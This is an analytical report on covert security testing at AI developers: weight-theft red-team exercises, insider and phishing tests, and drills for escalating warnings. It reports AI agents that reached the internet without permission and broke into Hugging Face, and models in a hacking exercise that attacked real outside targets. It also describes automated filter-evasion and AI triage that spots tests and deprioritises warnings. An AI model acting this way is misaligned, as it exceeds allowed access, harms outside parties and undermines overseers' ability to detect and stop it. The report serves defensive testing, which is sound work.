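With the SL4 limit in place, the testers could extract less than 12 gigabytes in twelve weeks, so they would have to attack the limit itself. They would look for a connection it does not cover, such as a backup line, and check whether an administrator could raise the limit and whether anybody would notice. An attacker with enough rights may be able to change a limit that exists only in network settings, so RAND prefers physical means such as low-capacity cables. A suitable flag would be moving 20 gigabytes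 out in a day, which takes 33 minutes at the old speed.

For SL4, RAND also recommends a cheap, permanent check in which a program inside the protected area keeps trying to contact an outside address. This would catch a newly opened connection long before the next covert test, but it would not show whether staff respond properly.

A tight limit, however, severely restricts how many people can use the model at once. Language models write in word fragments called tokens, which take up about four bytes each, so 1.6 kilobytes a second is 400 tokens a second. If each user receives 40 tokens a second, the protected area can serve ten people at once. A public product would need a huge number of such areas, each with its own copy of the weights, and a thief could take a different piece from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were very useful and compatible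 with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

### What differs from a bank

Banks and AI developers both run systems that they can't easily switch off. Payments have to go through, and a training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Developers can restart training from the last saved copy of the model, but an interruption is expensive. A cluster of 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $100,000 for every idle hour. Unnoticed errors in the model would be worse, since developers might not discover them until months later.

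The control team therefore needs somebody who knows the training schedule and can stop the blue team from isolating a cluster mid-run. It could also put the dummy in the storage for finished models and keep the testers out of the training cluster, but the test would then miss the weights of unfinished models, which a thief would also want. RAND distinguishes five places where weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, its public service, and installations at other organisations. If a test covers only two of these, the report should state that.

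Many of the clusters belong to cloud companies, which would have to consent to a test. Their staff may be the first to see the attack, and the test must not harm their other customers. The testers will probably have to avoid the companies' shared systems, even though a real attacker might start there. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can isolate weights well enough for SL4. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

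A developer has a few extremely valuable files and can't undo their theft, whereas a bank has millions of accounts and can often reverse a false payment or compensate the customer. Having so few files makes the test easier in one way, because all scenarios lead to the same few places and the red team can examine them thoroughly. RAND urges companies to keep all copies of the weights in a few controlled places, but below SL3 it accepts that researchers may have made others that nobody tracks. The red team might find such a copy and ignore the dummy. That would be one of the test's most useful results, although the testers must not take the copy.

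Testers at a bank mostly see customers' data and weaknesses in the bank's systems, but testers at an AI developer may also see how the company trains its models. RAND wants advanced red teams to have access to the system's design and code from SL3 upwards, which improves the test but can show testers more about how the models are trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that training methods are often simple enough to pass on in a conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. Limits on outgoing data can't stop a tester from remembering a good idea and taking it to a rival.

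The company can reduce this risk by showing testers the code that protects the weights but not the code that trains them. It can also divide the work so that no tester sees everything, and temporarily bar testers from working for competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend similar separation among a company's own researchers. However, limiting what testers see would make the attack less realistic, because a real intruder would read anything they found.

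### A few weeks against several years

The main objection to such a test is that it cannot imitate the attackers who matter most. A red team of six people working for twelve weeks has 72 person-weeks. RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, which is about 70 times as much. If the SL5 attacker's 1,000 people work for three years, they have more than 2,000 times as much as the red team. The real gap is larger still, because a state can also exploit software flaws unknown to the developer, intercept communications and may threaten or bribe staff.

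The objection is correct, but it limits only what the company can learn from a failed attack. If six people can take the dummy in twelve weeks, a state certainly could. If they fail, the company may have SL3 security against the routes they tried, but it has learned very little about SL4 and almost nothing about SL5. A developer that advertised a failed attack as proof of protection against states would be misusing the test.

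Leg-ups can make up for part of the difference. A state might spend eight months getting a researcher's password, which the control team can provide in a minute. But the team can only provide things it has thought of, and, as in tests of banks, the test doesn't assess the defences that the leg-up skips.

Testers can go further by assuming that a breach has already happened. They begin inside the network, perhaps even on the server that holds the dummy file, and try to get the file out. RAND recommends such attempts at SL4. It also recommends independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers could start behind each layer in turn and attack only the next one. This removes much of a state's advantage over the testers, because the company gives them the access that a state would spend years preparing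 to gain.

Conceding only the outer layers would not be enough, though, because the state may also know of a flaw in the last layer, for example in the device that limits outgoing data, and the testers might never find it. An assumed breach is probably still the best use of a small budget, since it concentrates the effort where a mistake would be irreversible.

Government testers could bring some of the missing methods. RAND wants the red team at SL4 to have proven experience with capable foreign intelligence services, and it expects companies to need help from the national security community to reach SL5. But an agency that uses a secret flaw in a test risks revealing it, and may prefer to save it for its own operations. The agency would also learn how to get into the company, so whether governments should lead such exercises depends partly on who should have that knowledge.

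AI agents are the newest solution, and they mainly address the shortage of labour. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) says that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals. If so, six testers with good agents can do much more than 72 person-weeks of work, although states can use agents too. Anthropic also compared an automated red-teaming system with participants in its bug bounty at getting around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it needed one or two days for work that took weeks or months in the bounty.

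Anthropic tested filters rather than a defended network, so the result shows how fast agents can search for weaknesses, but not that they could steal weights. Agents also can't physically enter a data centre or find out which engineers are in debt. If the agent runs on another company's servers, that company may receive a detailed record of the developer's defences.

Agents can also attack systems outside the agreed target. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access and their usual safeguards turned off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models acted against real targets outside the exercise in ten runs. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. A wrong step on a developer's live network could reach the real weights or a cloud company's other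 customers, so the control team would need technical barriers around the agents and a person who can stop them at once.

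## Testing controls on insiders without losing staff trust

The bribery scenario for the model weights assumes that an employee has already been bribed, so testers deceive only the defenders. However, it cannot show whether staff would fall for a fraudulent phone call or report an offer of money. To find that out, testers have to lie to people who have done nothing wrong, and a company that does this clumsily may damage goodwill more than it improves security.

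### A cooperating employee, a lie and a temptation

In the mildest insider test, an employee who knows about the exercise tries to exceed their own access. Suppose an engineer on a product team volunteers. The control team writes down what her job entitles her to do and lists a few things she should be unable to do, such as opening the weights storage, giving her account new rights, switching off a log or entering the server room. She then tries each item on the list during a normal working week. The company does well if a control blocks her or if somebody notices and escalates. The report should record blocks and alerts separately, because an insider can keep trying if the system blocks them without alerting anyone.

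An employee acting as a tester can also check whether colleagues scrutinise requests before approving them. If copying model weights requires a colleague's consent, she submits a request with a weak justification and sees whether the colleague questions it. She should not plead with friends or call in favours, because that would test their loyalty to her. She also needs protection, because a suspicious colleague may report her and a manager may want to dismiss her. The control team should hold a signed letter explaining her role, and tell her colleagues afterwards that she was acting on instructions.

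In a deception test, the testers lie to employees who don't know about the exercise. A tester might ring the helpdesk, claim to be a researcher who has lost a phone, and ask for a new login code. This tests the helpdesk's identity check, which UK regulators found weak or missing at some financial firms in 2025. The helpdesk passes if it reports the call and refuses to give out a code until it has rung the researcher back on a number from the company's records. A phishing email, which tries to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving away a password, tests the mail filter and the reporting system as well as the reader.

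Testers can also plant a temptation. For example, a fake recruiter from a rival company might befriend a researcher and then offer money for unpublished training methods. This tests the rule that staff report such approaches. Only a report counts as full success, because if the researcher refuses but tells nobody, the recruiter can try a colleague next. Interest in the job is not a failure, because changing employers is legal and common. The offer therefore has to include an explicit request for something forbidden, and the testers must stop before the researcher hands anything over.

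Recruiting can be hard to tell apart from spying. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, which includes allegations that recruiting was used as espionage. These are one side's claims in a commercial dispute, but a developer could reasonably want its staff to mention recruiters who ask odd questions.

| Kind of test | Whom the testers deceive | Control | Good result |
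|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating employee | The defenders, and anyone who must approve a request | Access rights, approvals, monitoring | A block, with an alert that somebody follows up |
| False call or message | The person who receives it | Identity checks, filters, reporting | Refusal and a prompt report |
| Planted temptation | The person who receives the offer | The duty to report approaches | A report, and action by the security team |

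### The alleged listening device at OpenAI

A criminal case from October 2026 illustrates what insider controls may have to stop. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the complaint. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera when the device was allegedly planted, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which allegedly recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television. Prosecutors also allege that he repeatedly asked a workplace software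 tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars.

On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). On 24 November a judge granted him release on a $1 million bond and remarked, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, citing his contacts with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December.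 The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Most security tests would miss the alleged act because it needed no stolen password or access to the weights. A phishing test would have been irrelevant, and a fake offer would have helped only if somebody had in fact approached the engineer and he had been willing to respond.

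A cooperating employee could test the relevant controls by trying to enter several restricted rooms and leave a harmless dummy device behind the furniture in each. The dummies should contain no microphones, because secret recording is the offence in the charge. The control team would note whether the door stopped the employee, whether anybody questioned them, and how many days it took for somebody to find each dummy. 凤凰网 gives the alleged date of planting as around 28 September, which would mean that OpenAI found the device in about two days. That is fast, but it matters whether a routine search or luck led to the find. Using dummies in several rooms could help a company tell the difference.

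The employee could also ask the company's software the same questions about rooms and calendars. Each question is harmless on its own, and hundreds of people probably ask something similar every week, so an alert for each one would be useless. The more interesting result is whether anybody connects the questions with repeated visits to a room the employee has no right to enter.

Companies should choose which staff to test based on what their access allows them to do. Testing foreign staff more closely in response to the case would probably be unlawful in many places. It would also be poor test design, because it would leave most of the people with access to the weights untested.

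### What "personnel integrity testing" can mean

The EU's code of practice asks for periodic personnel integrity testing but largely lets each company decide what that involves. A company could interpret it as sending staff a simulated phishing email every quarter, or as having undercover recruiters offer them money, which is closer to what "integrity testing" suggests.

RAND's work on weight security advises requiring several people to approve any full copy of a model's weights. Under that rule, any one person's honesty matters less, and the most useful integrity test may be to send approvers a poorly justified request and see whether they approve it. One corrupt researcher becomes a serious problem if the other approvers don't read what they sign.

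Police forces use the term "integrity test" in a stricter sense. The New York Police Department has run integrity tests since the 1990s, when the Mollen Commission inquiry exposed officers who robbed drug dealers and sold drugs. In a typical test, an undercover investigator hands an officer a "lost" wallet, or the department stages a crime scene with cash lying about, and investigators check whether the officer records all of it. The department tests some officers because they are already under suspicion and picks others at random.

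Targeted and random tests have different purposes, and an AI developer should keep them separate. A targeted test is part of an investigation into one person, and its result may end that person's career. The company's lawyers, and perhaps the police, should handle it, and a red team hired to examine the company's defences should not take part. A random test can provide some evidence about the workforce as a whole, though much less than a developer might hope.

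Suppose that 1,000 employees have useful access, and testers make a fake offer to 50 of them, chosen at random, but nobody accepts. By the same reasoning as for a run of detected attacks, this result is compatible with up to about 6% of employees, or roughly 60 people, being willing to accept, and a real buyer needs only one of them. A company also could not keep 50 fake offers secret for long, because researchers who receive strange offers tend to tell each other.

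An employee caught by the test may still be honest. Suppose that two of the 1,000 employees would really sell secrets and the test exposes each of them half the time, while 1% of honest employees play along for a while, out of curiosity or to collect evidence before reporting the recruiter. Testing everyone would flag, on average, one dishonest employee and about ten honest ones. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever dishonest employees are rare and honest ones sometimes behave oddly.

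The reporting rate is easier to measure. If 30 of the 50 employees report the offer, the company learns that its true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. It also learns what the security team did with the 30 reports, and whether anybody noticed that they described the same recruiter. The company could learn most of this from a much smaller test, and without offering money, by having the fake recruiter only ask prying questions. Leaving out the money would also bring the test closer to the banking rules, under which testers' contracts should rule out bribes.

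### What phishing tests have measured

Phishing tests are the only common form of staff deception with large published trials. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or specific to that email. The control group saw only an error message after clicking.

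Training made little difference. The trained groups clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise later had about 19% lower odds of clicking than those who started one but didn't finish, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between clicking and how recently an employee had taken the compulsory annual course.

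The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. A security chief could lower the click rate from one quarter to the next by choosing a less persuasive email. Boards and regulators should not accept a falling click rate as evidence of progress unless the emails are equally persuasive.

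Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, that share would have been nearly two thirds if everyone had been equally likely to fall for any given email. So some people click more than others, but a small group of careless employees doesn't account for all the clicks.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result at another university, using 17 fake email campaigns sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, which may include the demands of their jobs. But the paper estimates that the click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.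 The researchers suspect that falling for a fake attack without any consequences can make people bolder.

This is compatible with the small benefit at UC San Diego because the two studies made different comparisons. Ho and colleagues compared staff who got a training page with staff who got an error message, while Hydari and colleagues compared staff who clicked with staff who didn't. The San Diego result deserves more weight because staff were assigned to groups at random. An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, with more than 14,000 employees over 15 months, was more discouraging. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that voluntary training in that trial did not help and in some cases made employees more likely to fall for an attack.

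Phishing tests are therefore a weak way to train staff, but they can still be a good way to test a company. In the study by Hydari and colleagues, an average of 12.5% of recipients clicked and 5.6% reported the email. At those rates, if testers write to a team of 20 and each person acts independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one clicks and a 69% chance that at least one reports the email. Since the testers will probably get a click, the test should measure how soon the first report arrives, whether anybody removes the email from the other 19 inboxes, and what the testers can do with a stolen password in the meantime.

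At a well-defended developer, the answer to the last question should be "very little". Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may get more from spending it on technical measures, such as physical login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. A covert test can check whether those measures protect the accounts that lead to the model weights after somebody clicks a phishing link.

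### Suspicion and the honest employee

Critics argue that these tests punish people for being unlucky or helpful. The San Diego figures confirm that luck matters, since an employee who received the holiday email was about 17 times as likely to fail as one who received the Outlook email. Some jobs also require or reward helpfulness. A recruiter has to open files from strangers, and a helpdesk worker whose manager counts resolved calls has good reason to resolve them. Blaming the worker in such a case overlooks the manager's part in the failure.

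Critics also fear that the tests make staff suspicious. Researchers who have received a fake offer may wonder whether a friendly stranger at a conference works for their own security team. They may also dismiss a real approach as another test and not report it, which would make the company less safe than before. Suspicion may be especially harmful at AI developers because researchers need to discuss half-finished ideas freely with colleagues. If staff come to see the security team as an opponent, they may hesitate to tell it when they are worried about a model's safety.

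The best-known test to go wrong was at GoDaddy, an American company that registers web addresses. In December 2020, during the pandemic, it sent employees an email promising a $650 holiday bonus and asking for their details. About 500 people responded. Two days later they learned that there was no bonus, that they had failed a phishing test, and that they would have to retake their security training. After the story became public, GoDaddy apologised to its staff.

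GoDaddy did not need to promise a false bonus to find out whether its staff would click, although criminals do send such emails, especially in December. At UC San Diego Health, a test email about the dress code fooled 27.7% of its recipients, nearly as many as the most effective lure in the study, without making anyone expect money they would not receive. A cruel pretext may occasionally reveal something that a dull one would not, but given these results, testers should have to show why they need it.

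It is much less clear how often such tests damage trust. Ho and colleagues' research review cites interviews in which employees welcomed phishing tests as a chance to learn and stay alert, though people who volunteer for interviews may view the tests more favourably than their colleagues do. Other studies in the review found stress, weariness with constant warnings and lower confidence in one's ability to cope. These effects are harmful, but they don't directly show whether staff trust their employer less after a test. GoDaddy's experience shows that a test can cause anger, but not how long the anger lasts or whether it leads people to report fewer threats.

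Nearly all of this evidence concerns emails. A false job offer may last for weeks and involve several conversations, so it could hurt considerably more. An employee might turn down a real job or ask for a pay rise because of the false offer.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Companies that run these tests can tell staff in general terms that tests happen, keep names out of the results, ban cruel pretexts and explain everything afterwards. All four measures are sensible, but the evidence for them varies, and most of it concerns test quality rather than staff trust.

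| Safeguard | What the evidence suggests about the test | Evidence that it protects trust |
|---|---|---|
| General notice that tests happen | Staff in San Diego had it, and 56% still clicked | No direct measurement |
| No names in the results | One person's result depends heavily on the email | No direct measurement |
| No cruel pretexts | A dress-code email worked almost as well as the best lure | The GoDaddy case, which is a single example |
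| Debriefing | Some training pages reduce repeat clicking | No direct measurement |

General notice has the strongest case because it has so few drawbacks. UC San Diego Health's employees knew that phishing tests took place but not when, and many still clicked. The trial had no group without such notice, so it can't show whether the notice lowered the click rate a little. A developer could include the notice as a sentence in every employment contract and repeat it once a year. The notice should cover phone calls and approaches from outside as well as emails, because an employee who has agreed to receive fake emails has not obviously agreed to be approached by a fake recruiter.

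UC San Diego Health also assured its staff that the results would not affect their employment. The theory that people grow bolder when failure has no consequences is some reason not to make such a promise, but punishment seems a bad remedy when more than half of the staff would eventually incur it. Improving what people see after they click may work better. Hydari and colleagues found that the tendency to click again largely disappeared when the training page dealt with the emotions and mental shortcuts that the email exploited, or when it explicitly encouraged people to report such messages. The study was not a randomised comparison of pages, so this is only a promising idea for developers to try.

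Anonymity is harder to promise when a test tempts staff to do something wrong. A company can easily overlook who clicked on a link, but it can hardly ignore a researcher with access to the weights who agreed to sell them, and its lawyers might not let it. Before the test, the control team has to decide which conduct anonymity won't cover and tell staff. If the company is unwilling to do so, it should not present the exercise as an anonymous check on its controls, because employees will learn otherwise the first time somebody is caught and will not believe the next promise.

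This is a strong reason to use fake bribes last or not at all. A cooperating employee can test access, approvals and monitoring while deceiving very few people, and false calls to the helpdesk test a weakness that criminals already exploit. A developer learns little about its workforce from a fake bribe, which may also wrongly implicate honest people and strains trust the most.

Staff should be debriefed quickly. The San Diego staff got no explanation beyond the training page, which may be enough for an email. Somebody who has talked to a false recruiter should be told in person within days that it was a test and why it was run, and should be able to complain to someone outside the security team. Those who reported the approach should be told that their report arrived and what happened next. In a bank's covert test, the defenders replay the full attack with the red team afterwards, and the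 helpdesk worker who took the false call should be treated no worse.

A large developer could measure for itself how the tests affect trust. It could randomly assign departments to be tested in the first or second half of the year, and give all of them the same short anonymous survey before and after the first round. It could also count how often people in each department report real suspicious messages, lost badges or strangers in the corridor. If the tested departments report these less often than the others, the tests are discouraging staff from giving warnings the company needs.

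## Testing whether warnings reach the people who must act

OpenAI had several warnings before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the message board. They decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When an outage led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI began to stop the evaluation runs on 19 July, about seven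 weeks after its staff first noticed a problem.

A covert test can look for such gaps before an emergency occurs. The control team plants a realistic warning and records who receives it, what they do with it and how long each step takes.

### What the published procedures contain

An escalation procedure should specify who assesses a warning, who can stop the work, and who outside the company must be told. Developers publish only some of this information.

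OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises an internal plan for AI safety incidents. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Response teams investigate and contain it, and the company decides whether it must notify an authority. The summary gives no time limits and does not name the person who can stop a training run. OpenAI has a separate plan for cyber attacks, so a warning about a model that is breaking into a network could end up being handled under neither plan.

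In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across several departments. The institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Under one precise rule it has published, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A tester can check whether responders who are still unsure after 30 minutes pause the activity.

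Release decisions follow their own process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI is now rewriting that document, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy but did not lower its existing safeguards. Testers at Anthropic could still measure how soon a warning reaches someone who can order a pause, but without that commitment they would have less to judge the decision against.

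### How long the law allows

Developers also have deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the EU's code of practice, the deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
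| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cyber security breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

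In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In New York, they will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU code also asks for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

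Not every alarming event triggers one of these reporting deadlines. Under SB 53, stolen weights are a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but only for models on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face may fall outside the Act because it was never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

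A test can check whether the company would have the facts for an incident report in time. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a report under the Act must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. After a planted warning, the control team can ask the legal department to fill in those four items from the records staff kept.

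The public will not learn much about escalation from real incident reports. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a records request, though the state will produce a report on the incidents starting in 2027.

All these deadlines are too long to use as targets for stopping a dangerous model. OpenAI's agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. A developer could meet every legal deadline and still let a run like that continue overnight, so it needs much shorter targets of its own.

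### Planting a warning and following it

The warning could be a fake evaluation result, placed among real ones, that suggests a model in training has tried to escape its test environment. This would test the on-call staff and their managers. The warning could also be an email to the company's public safety address from someone posing as a university researcher who has found a dangerous flaw in a released model. The email would also test whether anybody reads that inbox at the weekend and knows whom to call.

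Either warning should clearly cross a threshold in the written procedure. If it is ambiguous, an employee who does nothing may have been right, and the test result will be open to dispute. The control team can take the wording from a real past alert and change the names and dates. It should also keep the invented result out of any records that managers use to decide on a release.

Deciding who may know about the test is harder than in a simulated theft. Under the banking rules, the control team includes people at the top of the reporting chain so that they can intercept an alarm. But if the executive who can pause a run knows about the test, the company learns only how long the warning took to reach her, not whether she would have acted on it. She could instead hand over to a deputy who doesn't know, with a control team member placed among the engineers who would carry out the deputy's order,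 ready to intercept it.

The test needs four measures. Time to acknowledgement runs from when the warning appears until a person confirms having read it, so an automatic receipt does not count. Time to authority runs from the same moment until somebody who can stop the activity has enough information to decide, so an unread email does not count. The control team also records the decision and where the warning stopped or, if it arrived late, where it waited longest.

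These measures help distinguish OpenAI's two failures, neither of which a faster paging system would have fixed. The observation in May was not passed on between teams, so it never reached the leaders who handled the outage in July. The alert of 27 June reached on-call staff, but they made the wrong decision.

### A Saturday evening at an invented developer

At Ostrey, an imaginary AI developer, staff must acknowledge a severe alert within 15 minutes. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30, they must phone the duty executive, who can pause any training run. To test this, the control team sets up a small training run with no value and plants an evaluation result suggesting that the model being trained used a stolen login to reach another server.

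| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 19:00 | The alert appears | – |
| 19:09 | The on-call researcher acknowledges it | 9 minutes |
| 19:41 | She cannot rule it out and posts in the safety team's chat channel | 41 minutes |
| 21:15 | A colleague reads the post and emails the duty executive about an "odd result" | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Sunday 08:20 | The executive reads the email and rings the researcher | 13 hours 20 minutes |
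| 08:35 | He orders a pause | 13 hours 35 minutes |
| 08:52 | An engineer stops the run, and the control team ends the test | 13 hours 52 minutes |

Ostrey met its target for acknowledgement, but the warning took more than 13 hours to reach somebody with authority. It was unread for 12 hours and 39 minutes, mostly in the executive's inbox. He took only 15 minutes to decide, so training him to decide faster would save almost no time. The colleague's wording also added to the delay, because "odd result" gave him no reason to check his email again before bed.

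Ostrey could fix this by having the paging system automatically ring the duty executive if nobody has closed a severe alert after 45 minutes. It should then repeat the test with a different researcher on call, since one success could be luck. These drills take much less work than a twelve-week attack, so a company could run one every month. If the warning reached the right person within an hour in all twelve drills in a year, the true success rate would probably be at least 78%, by the same calculation as for a run of detected attacks.

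### The mystery patients of New York

The closest precedent comes from hospitals. Between December 2015 and May 2016, New York City sent actors posing as patients with symptoms of infectious disease into emergency departments without warning staff. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports on 95 of these "mystery patient" drills at 49 hospitals. In 53 drills, the actor had a painted measles rash and claimed to have recently been to Europe. In the other 42, the actor described a fever, breathing problems and a trip to the Middle East, which together suggested Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a dangerous viral infection.

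No more than two employees at each hospital knew about the drill. One of them brought in an evaluator, who sat in the department and timed what happened. Staff passed if they gave the actor posing as a patient a mask and isolated them. The organisers counted the drill as a failure if the actor waited more than 30 minutes for an initial assessment. The actor ended the drill after a doctor or other clinician had first examined them.

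Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the drills, and 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least once. The median time from entry was 1.5 minutes to a mask and 8.5 minutes to isolation, but the slowest isolation took 57 minutes. The isolation median excludes the 19 drills in which staff never isolated the patient. A developer that measures its own warnings should likewise report how many arrived before reporting how fast they arrived.

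When staff asked about recent travel, they masked and isolated the patient in 88% of drills, compared with 21% when they did not ask. Staff who ask may be more careful in general, but the answer itself plausibly prompted them to act. The equivalent at an AI developer might be asking whether anybody has seen the same behaviour before. Asking that in July could have connected OpenAI's outage with the observations in May.

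In 2026 the New York City Health Department and Bellevue Hospital ran similar drills. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands in which the actor posed as a patient who had symptoms of bird flu and had handled a sick duck. Staff masked and isolated the patient in only 60% of them. That does not show a decline, because the disease was different and many drills took place in outpatient clinics and urgent care centres. On arrival, staff asked about travel in 58 drills and about contact with sick animals in just seven. They were screening for a previous outbreak, and a developer whose escalation rules list only past incidents could make the same mistake.

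Kyaw and colleagues also tracked whether clinical teams passed the warning on. In 40 of the 73 drills, the team told the facility's infection control staff or planned to, with a median time of 34 minutes. Roughly half of the teams also decided to notify the health department. The drill ended at that decision, so the organisers could measure it without sending the department a false report.

Such figures depend heavily on how success is defined. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports 49 successes in 50 drills at the city's community health centres, but a mask or a referral to the medical team was enough to count as a success. None of these studies compared secret drills with announced ones, so they show that an organisation can run such tests many times and get useful measurements, but not how much the secrecy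 added. In 2026 the organisers gave each facility's coordinator a page about bird flu before the drill, and Kyaw and colleagues admit that some staff may have learned of the drill in advance.

### False alarms, and real alarms that look like tests

A hospital loses little when it isolates an actor for a few minutes. At an AI developer, a planted alert could cause a costly halt to real training under a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute one, so Ostrey's alert concerned a worthless decoy run. If the decoy uses 64 chips at $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6,100 for a weekend, and staff can stop it without damage. The decoy also lets the company test the order to pause, which the control team would otherwise have to intercept.

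Automation makes the test harder to contain. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision. A control team cannot intercept a program that acts within a second, so it would have to confine the planted alert to the decoy by technical means. The team must also watch for a real emergency during the test and reveal the exercise at once if responders are needed elsewhere.

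A false report to a regulator could be more embarrassing than a lost hour of training. The control team needs somebody in the legal department who sees every outgoing incident report and can hold back one about the test. As in the bird flu drills, the measurement can stop at the decision to notify. An employee who thinks managers are burying the warning may still go directly to an authority. The company should then immediately tell the authority that the warning was a test, and should not discipline the employee for taking it seriously.

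Over time, frequent drills give staff reason to assume that an alarm is a test. Suppose a developer has four genuine severe alarms a year and runs twelve identical-looking drills. Three quarters of its severe alarms are then drills, and an analyst woken at night would be right to guess that the alarm is probably one of them. With one drill a year, the share falls to a fifth. A company with few real alarms could run most of its monthly drills on less severe warnings. It should also tell staff to act on every alarm without first asking whether it is a test, and praise people who respond quickly to a drill.

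Keeping a test secret is harder at AI developers because AI systems may help sort the alerts. If such a system can search the company's email, calendars and documents, it may find the test plan and flag the alert to the analyst as resembling a planned exercise. The control team should therefore keep all its papers, including meeting invitations with revealing titles, outside the company's systems.

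The system might also detect an invented warning from its content alone, since models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. If it then lowers the warning's priority, the test will record a failure that might not happen with a real warning. The control team should keep a copy of what the system received and what it passed on, and compare these records with how the system handles real warnings.

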